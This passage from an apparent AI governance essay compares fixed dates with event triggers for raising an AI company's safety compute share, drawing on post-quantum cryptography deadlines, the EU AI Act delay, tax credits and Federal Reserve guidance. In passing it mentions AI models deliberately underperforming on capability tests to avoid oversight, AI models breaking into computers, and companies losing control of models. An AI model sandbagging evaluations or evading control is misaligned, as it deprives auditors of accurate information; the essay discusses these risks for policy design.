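The first two rows come from NSA (2026), an October announcement by the National Security Agency, which oversees the security of military and intelligence networks. The next two come from *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June. NIST proposed the dates in the last row in a November 2024 draft and kept them in the final report of October 27, 2026. Regenscheid (2026) summarized the draft in slides for a March conference.

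The Hacker News (2026) describes the June order as pulling the government's timeline forward by four to five years, but that is true only of the most important systems. Vought's memo still gives agencies until 2035 for the rest. Other governments have chosen different dates under the same uncertainty. Australia plans to finish by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*.

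### Counting back from an unknown arrival

The dates are so early mainly because replacing encryption is slow. Encryption is built into browsers, bank terminals, satellites and door locks, and NIST estimates that getting the new methods into all of them could take 10 to 20 years. From August 2024 to the end of 2035 is a little over 11 years, so meeting even the latest American date would require the work to go about as fast as NIST thinks it can.

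There is also a reason to finish well before the computer arrives. A spy agency can record encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once it has the machine. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the two considerations into a simple sum:

latest safe start = arrival of the quantum computer − years the data must stay secret − years the replacement takes

If a computer that can break current encryption arrives in 2040, the data must stay secret for ten years, and replacing the encryption takes another ten, the work should have started in 2020. The lead time for safety research is calculated the same way, but without the secrecy term. An agency can therefore meet its deadline and still be too late. If the computer arrives in 2036, messages that must stay secret for ten years needed the new encryption by 2026, and an agency that switches in 2035 will have exposed nine years of them.

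The order probably asks for key agreement a year before signatures because keys protect messages that somebody may already be recording, while signatures are at risk only once somebody can forge them. The NSA points to an exception. Some devices have their signature checks built into hardware that is hard to change later, so a device bought today with the old kind of check could remain open to forgery for as long as it is in use.

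The dates did little to prepare agencies. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory steps it examined. It found gaps in expertise, lists of systems that needed changing, funding and plans for testing. The auditors warned that this could leave sensitive data open to later decryption (Geller, 2026, *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*). The June order gave agencies nearer dates but made the work "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it gives nobody a right to sue if an agency is late. Most of the people responsible would leave the 2035 deadline to their successors, and Westover's doubt about promises for 2029 seems to apply here too.

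### The weaknesses found in 2026

All of these dates were set on the assumption that the danger would come from a quantum computer, but a different danger appeared first. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each of them, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical flaws in certain encryption methods on which internet security relies. An attacker could exploit such flaws without a quantum computer. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that NIST's new standards rest on different mathematics and are not affected.

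A public hint had come in the summer, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakened the HAWK signature scheme. The paper also described a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The government responded before the companies spoke. On December 2 the NSA told the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new methods, mentioning the AI companies' discoveries alongside the older worry about quantum computers (NSA 2026, press release). This was 30 days before the requirement for new products was due to start (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The accompanying guidance also told operators to find and remove several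 unapproved encryption methods, some of which are common on websites (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA and two other agencies said in a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

None of these announcements set a new deadline for the whole government, and neither did Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), in which eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move. The only definite new date came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to switch their own systems several years from now but will instead do it in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. That is less than seven months away, compared with NIST's 10 to 20 years. The two figures are compatible because a young software company controls most of its own systems and can update them remotely,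 while NIST has to allow for old machines that their owners have forgotten.

Not everyone thought the announcements were well handled. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to move quickly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the government would not say which encryption was weak, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. An event trigger, such as a rule to replace encryption once somebody found a serious weakness in it, would have been very hard to apply here. Almost nobody outside the two companies and the government could have confirmed that such a weakness had been found, much as outsiders can't check METR's conclusions about Anthropic from a redacted report. Because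 a schedule already existed, a bank could know what to install even though it learned very little from the announcement.

### What the existing schedule was worth

The people who set the dates were wrong about where the danger would come from, and may turn out to be wrong about when. The work done to meet the dates was still useful, because replacing the old cryptographic methods deals with both dangers. In July, after the attack on HAWK, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing them (quoted on a software developer's blog, Willison 2026). He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that encryption could use. If the same weaknesses had come to light in 2022, there would have been promising candidates to replace the old methods but no finished standards,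 and products take years to follow a standard.

The dates deserve less credit for this than it first appears. Vought's memo describes the standards as the result of a ten-year process, so NIST began roughly six years before the 2035 goal existed. That early start on the slow work of developing standards saved time in December, and NIST made it without a deadline for anyone else. The dates came later and mostly set when agencies and suppliers should use the standards. A safety schedule that only fixed percentages for 2028 would leave out the early start, which worked best in this example.

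The outcome was also partly luck. The June order defines post-quantum methods as ones designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers, so resisting classical attacks was always part of the aim. But nothing guaranteed that AI would find flaws in the old mathematics and not in the new standards. AI weakened HAWK, a post-quantum scheme, before anyone had adopted it. On December 3 NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's recent results and remained confident in its standards, but it called for a fresh look at its projections because AI was improving so quickly.

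Officials have partly planned for the possibility that they are wrong about the replacement. Vought tells agencies to make their systems cryptographically agile, which means agencies can swap one algorithm for another with little disruption, for example by choosing it in a settings file instead of building it into the program. He also permits hybrid systems, which use an old and a new method together so that an attacker has to break both, though he calls them a complicated and costly stopgap.

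A safety schedule could leave room to change which problems the safety share goes to. Safety researchers may spend two years preparing for models that hide their goals and then find that the urgent problem is models that break into other people's computers. A company can switch its chips to a different experiment within a day, but staff and tools take longer to redirect. A schedule that specified which safety problems the higher share must go to would be easier to audit, but it would commit the company to a guess about the danger as well as a guess about the date.

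After the discoveries, the government had to decide more than whether to move the replacement date forward. Soghoian, citing a Reuters report, wrote that the NSA had made the companies shut down AI cryptography research and had proposed rules for future work. Soghoian thinks that stopping such research is unwise and won't work, and the joint statement argues that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from finding the same things.

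### The AI Act's missing standards

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its last article sets out when each part applies. Bans on practices such as social scoring started in February 2025, and duties for companies that make general-purpose models started in August 2025. The rules for high-risk AI were to apply from August 2, 2026 to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from August 2, 2027 to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and machinery.

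Legislators knew that high-risk AI existed, but they didn't know whether companies would be able to tell what compliance meant. The act requires, among other things, risk management, good data, record keeping, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and it leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Companies can also comply without following one, but they then have to persuade the authorities with their own arguments.

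The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies to write these standards by the end of April 2025, which would have left companies about 15 months to apply them. The bodies missed the deadline and expected the work to continue well into 2026. Some national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the act, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

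In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause before key obligations of the EU AI Act took effect. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

Its proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, replaced the two dates with an event trigger. The high-risk rules would start after the Commission had decided that standards or other adequate support were available, and companies would then get six or twelve months' notice. If that decision never came, the rules would start anyway on a backstop date. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both took the trigger out in the positions they adopted in March 2026. The text they agreed in May kept the backstop dates and made them the only dates:

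| | Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Parliament and Council, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | Six months after the decision, or December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of products | August 2, 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, or August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |

### Both sides appealed to legal certainty

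The Commission argued that a date gives a company little certainty if the company can't find out what it must do by then. Without standards, a firm might redesign its hiring software at great expense in early 2026 and learn a year later that the standard required something else. Tying the start date to the standards would at least ensure that companies had the means to meet their duties before those duties applied.

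Parliament and the Council wanted certainty about when the rules would start. Under the trigger, a firm would have known only that they would start between six months after an unscheduled decision and December 2027. It would have had to hire compliance staff for the earlier possibility or wait and risk being unprepared. The Commission would also have made the decision under pressure from companies that wanted it to wait. A standards committee with many members from industry would have had less reason to hurry. American legislators reached a similar conclusion about analog television when they replaced a test of household readiness with a fixed date.

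The drawback of the fixed dates is that the rules can no longer start early. If the Commission had found the support adequate at the end of 2026, the trigger would have brought in the hiring rules at the end of June 2027, five months before the date legislators chose. The trigger could have started those rules early only if the Commission had decided before June 2, 2027. Because the standards were running so late, Parliament and the Council probably gave up a few months at most in exchange for a date that companies could budget for.

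Others objected to any delay. Companies that had prepared for the 2026 date had already spent money that slower competitors could now put off spending. The EU's data protection authorities worried about fundamental rights during the delay and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties. The change was meant to improve certainty, but for about half a year, between the proposal and the agreement in May, nobody knew for sure whether the rules would apply that August.

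The delay also widens an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by August 2030. Sixteen more months means more exempt systems. The exemption also creates another case of pull-forward, because it gives a company with a nearly finished product good reason to release it in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

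One of the act's dates did hold. Makers of general-purpose models, including the leading AI companies, had to start meeting their duties on August 2, 2025, and they did so with the help of a code of practice that independent experts drafted in under a year. The code was due in May and came out on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began. The same companies lobbied against the act that summer, so the most obvious difference from the dates that slipped is that the means of complying was ready in time. This fits what happened with refiners and electric cars.

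### Who could move the dates

The encryption dates moved earlier quickly. The president changed them with a single order, which gave the budget office 90 days to issue instructions, and Vought issued them in two days. Anthropic and OpenAI needed no order to move earlier, because a deadline is only the latest permitted date. The EU's dates could change only if the Commission proposed it and both Parliament and the Council accepted. They agreed in less than six months, which is quick for European legislation, and they had to be quick because the old date would otherwise have applied.

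So a slow procedure did not protect the European dates, but that does not show that a quick one is better. A president who can bring a deadline forward in a day can delay it just as quickly, and nobody has yet had much reason to ask for a delay.

Who benefits explains more of the difference in direction. A company that replaces weak encryption protects its own secrets, so it wants to move sooner when it learns of a weakness. Following the high-risk rules mostly protects job applicants and borrowers, and a company can use late standards as an argument for moving later. Both incentives apply to a safety share. An AI company doesn't want to lose control of its own models, but most of the people harmed would be outsiders, and the chips it gives up would have helped it compete with its rivals. Alarming evidence might therefore lead one company to raise its share early, as it led two companies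 to hurry their encryption, while the rest ask the regulator for more time.

If a regulator defined safety research late, AI developers would have the same excuse for delay that missing standards gave companies in Europe. A delay as long as Europe's would also do much more harm, because sixteen months could cover nearly all of Gan's dangerous period.

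## Combining dates with events

A rule can combine a date with a triggering event, though European legislators chose a date instead of a trigger. The rule can raise the safety share when either occurs, or only after both have. It can also use an event to start a countdown, or a date to start a review of the evidence. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that nobody can time a pause precisely because nobody knows when the critical period will come. The essay recommends restrictions that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn more. A fixed schedule lacks this flexibility, but adding an event can provide some.

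### Whichever comes first

The simplest combination raises the safety share on a fixed date or when a trigger fires, whichever happens first. The European Commission's proposal for high-risk AI had this form, with a backstop date as the latest possible start. Under this rule, the company raises the share too late only if the date falls after the danger point and the trigger has not fired by then.

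Take the company that committed itself to month 8.6 and then saw the median forecast for the danger point fall from 24 months to 12. Its date now has a 34% chance of being late. Suppose it adds a trigger that misses 30% of the time, independently of whether the date is late. The chance that both fail is

0.34 × 0.30 ≈ 0.10

The company is back at the 10% it started with, and it hasn't had to move the date.

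A trigger sensitive enough to catch 70% of early danger points will sometimes give a false alarm when the danger is still years away. How much this matters depends on how good the date is. The figures here assume a penalty of 1 for each month early and 9 for each month late, and that a trigger that works fires exactly at the danger point. On the new forecast, the trigger reduces the company's penalty by about 6.7 on average. A false alarm in month 4 would raise the share 4.6 months before the date and add at most 4.6 to the penalty, so even frequent false alarms would be acceptable. On the original forecast, the date was late only 10% of the time, so the trigger reduces the penalty by only about 1.5 and is clearly worth having only if the chance of such a false alarm is below about a third.

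The 10% also depends on the two failures being independent, and they may well not be. The date is late when AI has improved faster than expected, and the trigger may not measure whatever caused the faster improvement. Pretraining loss, for example, largely misses gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference in ability between GPT-4o and o3. Another such gain would bring the danger point forward without setting off a trigger based on loss. If the trigger misses 60% of the time in the cases where the date is late, the company's chance of being late is 20% instead of 10%.

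Some triggers probably have the opposite bias. Break-ins like the one by OpenAI's models in July 2026 should be more common when AI is improving quickly, so a trigger based on incidents is more likely to fire when the scheduled date would come too late.

### Whichever comes later

A rule can instead raise the share only once both the date has passed and the trigger has fired. This protects a company against raising its share too early, but makes it more likely to raise it too late, because a late date or a missed trigger is now enough to cause a delay. The table gives the chance of being late when the date is late 34% of the time and the trigger misses 30% of the time.

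| How the failures are related | Whichever comes first | Whichever comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 54% |
| The trigger misses 60% of the time when the date is late | 20% | 44% |
| The trigger misses only when the date is late | 30% | 34% |

Congress used this form in 2022 for two tax credits, one for producing clean electricity and one for investing in the plants that produce it. The credits had no fixed end date, according to Resources for the Future, a research institute. The old wording, which CustomsMobile reproduces in its notes to the statute, delayed the phase-out until the later of 2032 and the year in which the Treasury determined that emissions from American power stations were at or below 25% of their 2022 level. If emissions had reached that level in 2029, companies would still have had the full credits until 2032. If emissions had reached it in 2045, companies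 would have had the full credits until then.

Emissions go up and down with the weather and the economy, so they could have dipped below 25% for a year and then risen again. According to PolicyRisk's *Section 45Y Clean Electricity Production Credit*, the Treasury decided in January 2025 that its determination would be irreversible, so the credits would have shrunk over the four years after it even if emissions had risen again. This gave investors certainty, but also meant a single unusual year could have ended the support. A safety trigger based on one noisy test would have the same problem.

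None of this took effect. On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a tax and spending law that ended the credits early for wind and solar power. According to National Law Review, a project now loses them if construction starts after July 4, 2026 and the plant enters service after December 31, 2027. For other kinds of clean electricity, Congress removed the emissions condition and left only the year 2032. In *Navigating the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), K&L Gates expected developers to rush to begin construction before the deadline, which would be another case of pull-forward. The emissions condition was meant to keep the credits going for as long as the country needed them, but it lasted less than three years because a later Congress did not want the credits.

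Waiting for both a date and an event is a poor way to raise a safety share, but it could be a good way to lower one. The plans that do best in Gan's model cut the share back to 5% before the end of the dangerous period, and a company that has given up 40% of its research computing will be eager to do the same. A rule could forbid the cut until a stated date had passed and auditors had agreed that the extra safety work was no longer necessary. If either condition were wrong, the share would usually stay high for too long, which is less harmful than cutting it too early.

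### A clock that starts with an event

With a waiting period, a company needs to know how long to wait after an event but doesn't have to forecast when the event will happen. Amodei (2026) announced one for Anthropic in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use the model immediately, so any AI research it does in that period should be for safety or security, though Anthropic is not obliged to give it much of that research to do. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

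Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company, though Amodei said that Anthropic may increase its own period over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer period unless competitors do too. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

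Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these periods would gain. Lifland estimates the delay to the full automation of AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
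|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions. The figures for the longer period are based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. For comparison, Dean and Larsen expect about a year from a strict cap on computing power for capabilities research.

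The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 14-day-old model has a time horizon about 8% or 9% shorter than the newest model's, and a 60-day-old model has one about a third shorter. Häggström estimates that the 14-day wait would add up to a delay of 84 days, assuming six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control and no progress during the waits. That is more than twice what Gould and Bostock found, but he still considers it hopelessly inadequate.

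A much longer wait would do more, and the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. At the same doubling time, such models would have less than a fifth of the newest model's time horizon. The advantage of this lag over a calendar schedule is that it slows research most when AI is improving fastest, which is also when a scheduled date is likely to come too late. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the company loses little. People who doubt that AI will ever improve itself rapidly may accept the rule because they expect it to hold companies back very little.

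elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think that a cap on computing power is about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately while the lag has more lasting benefits. A minimum safety share with fixed dates could take the place of the cap in this combination, provided that the computing power came out of capabilities research.

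A waiting period needs a definite start, but training has no obvious last day, since companies keep adjusting a model after its main run. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes starting the period when the company sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the exact version of the model. The company could then use that version only for safety testing for 10 days, a period that might eventually rise to 90. The start date would be indisputable, but companies could dispute which models the rule covers, since it would apply only to those "substantially more capable" than the last one to complete its wait. annawang would penalize a company that wrongly said a model was exempt. Letting safety researchers use the model early also gives a company a reason to relabel its capabilities research as safety research, so the AI Futures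 Project suggests restricting safety research to computing power whose results the company has to publish.

A company could set a similar deadline for raising its safety share, for example to 40% within 60 days of filing the code for a model that passed some threshold. Its safety teams would know how long they had to prepare. But the 60 days would add to any delay in noticing that the model had passed, so the threshold would have to be well below the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

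Anthropic's other measure, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, gains even less time by itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate of two or three days accounts for the research that continues during the delay. Anthropic's next product may come out six weeks late, but the company will have better methods when it starts training. The delay may have done more good through how people used the time. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already left the main capabilities teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following them.

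### A review on a fixed date

The training delay also had a planned end date of January 2027, but Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer to start training if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A safety schedule could have outside reviewers make a similar judgment. For example, the safety share would rise to 40% on January 1, 2028, unless the company had persuaded the reviewers that the increase was unnecessary.

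This reverses the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence clearly supports the increase in 20% of reviews, clearly counts against it in another 20%, and is ambiguous in the remaining 60%. The increase happens 20% of the time if somebody has to prove it is necessary, but 80% of the time if the company has to prove it is unnecessary, because the default applies whenever the evidence is ambiguous. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that ambiguous evidence will be common.

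The company also holds most of the evidence. Under an ordinary event trigger, a company that wants to keep its safety share low benefits from keeping its test results secret. At a dated review, it has to show them to the reviewers or accept the increase. The results it shows may still be misleading. The AI Futures Project worries that companies could make their models deliberately do badly on tests of AI research. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on such tasks to see what they can really do, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of it.

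The exhaust limits of 1970 worked in much this way, since carmakers had to show that they needed a delay. The judges who sent William Ruckelshaus's refusal to grant one back to him agreed that carmakers had this burden, but they also held that the EPA had to give a reasoned defense of the method behind its own, more optimistic prediction. Their ruling moved part of the burden back to the regulator, even though the law seemed clear. A safety schedule would need to state how strong the company's evidence must be and what happens if the reviewers can't agree. It should also limit any delay, perhaps to a single six-month extension, with a smaller increase in the safety share in the meantime.

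A review can prevent an increase that would come years too early, but it cannot fix a date that is too late, because the danger point will already have passed. If a company wins an unjustified delay, the increase will come even later. A review therefore works best with an early date, which is more likely to be too early than too late.

### Why the Federal Reserve gave up dates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publicly switched from dates to thresholds in its guidance on interest rates. By the summer of 2011, it had held short-term rates near zero for more than two years. It wanted businesses and households to believe that rates would stay low, so its rate-setting committee began to say how long they would.

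| Committee's statement | How long rates would probably stay near zero |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | At least through mid-2013 |
| January 2012 | At least through late 2014 |
| September 2012 | At least through mid-2015 |
| December 2012 | At least while unemployment was above 6.5%, if projected inflation was no higher than 2.5% and people's long-term inflation expectations stayed stable |

The date until which the Fed expected to keep rates low moved back two years in 13 months. Each date was partly a forecast of when the economy would be strong enough for higher rates, and the recovery was repeatedly weaker than the committee expected. By September 2012 the committee also intended to keep rates low for some time after the recovery had strengthened. A business that heard "mid-2015" could not easily tell whether the Fed expected a weaker economy, a reason to invest less, or was promising more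 help, a reason to invest more.

The thresholds mostly solved this. If hiring picked up, everybody could expect an earlier increase, and the committee did not have to vote on a new date. The unemployment rate was also a good measure because a separate agency, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, publishes it every month. The inflation condition was less independent because it relied on the committee's own projection.

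Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, stressed that the thresholds were not triggers, so crossing one would only lead the committee to consider raising rates. Unemployment then fell toward the 6.5% threshold faster than the committee had expected, partly because some people had stopped looking for work, and 6.5% no longer indicated as healthy an economy as it had seemed to in 2012. In December 2013 the committee said it would probably keep rates near zero well after unemployment fell below 6.5%. It dropped the threshold in March 2014, a month before unemployment fell below it. It first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%.

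The Fed was describing its own future decisions and could revise them at any meeting, so its dates were much weaker than dates in a law. The episode is still a fair reason to avoid a schedule that follows the latest forecast, because Kokotajlo's median moved more in 2025 than the Fed's date did in those 13 months. It also gives reason to doubt thresholds for AI. The Fed's threshold lost much of its meaning in little more than a year even though hardly anyone disputed the figure it used, and there is no monthly figure for AI's abilities that companies and governments both accept.

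### Arguments that cannot delay the increase

The main objection to all these combinations is that an event clause brings back the disputes about measurement that a date avoids. The harm from these disputes depends on what happens to the safety share while people argue. Suppose the date is January 2028 and a model passes the threshold in June 2027.

| Rule | Share rises if everyone agrees at once | Share rises if agreement takes nine months |
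|---|---|---|
| Date alone | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Trigger alone | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| Whichever comes first | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| Whichever comes later | January 2028 | March 2028 |

If the event can only bring the increase forward, a company that prolongs the argument over whether it has happened can delay the increase only until the date it had already accepted. Auditors can also use a cruder test, because a mistaken reading adds at most some months of extra safety work. If the share cannot rise without the event, the company benefits from every month of argument and never has a reason to stop. A dated review is closer to the first, safer arrangement, as long as the share rises on the review date if the argument is still unresolved.

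The trigger can still do harm indirectly, by making a later date look acceptable. If the company expects its trigger to catch 70% of early danger points, it will count only 30% of the harm from being late, and the ratio of that harm to the harm from being early falls from 9:1 to 2.7:1. On the original 24-month forecast, the percentile rule then gives month 14.7 instead of month 8.6. If the trigger proves useless, the chance of being late is 27% instead of 10%. Something similar happened in Europe, where legislators removed the Commission's trigger but kept its later backstop dates. A company would do better to choose its date as if it had no trigger.
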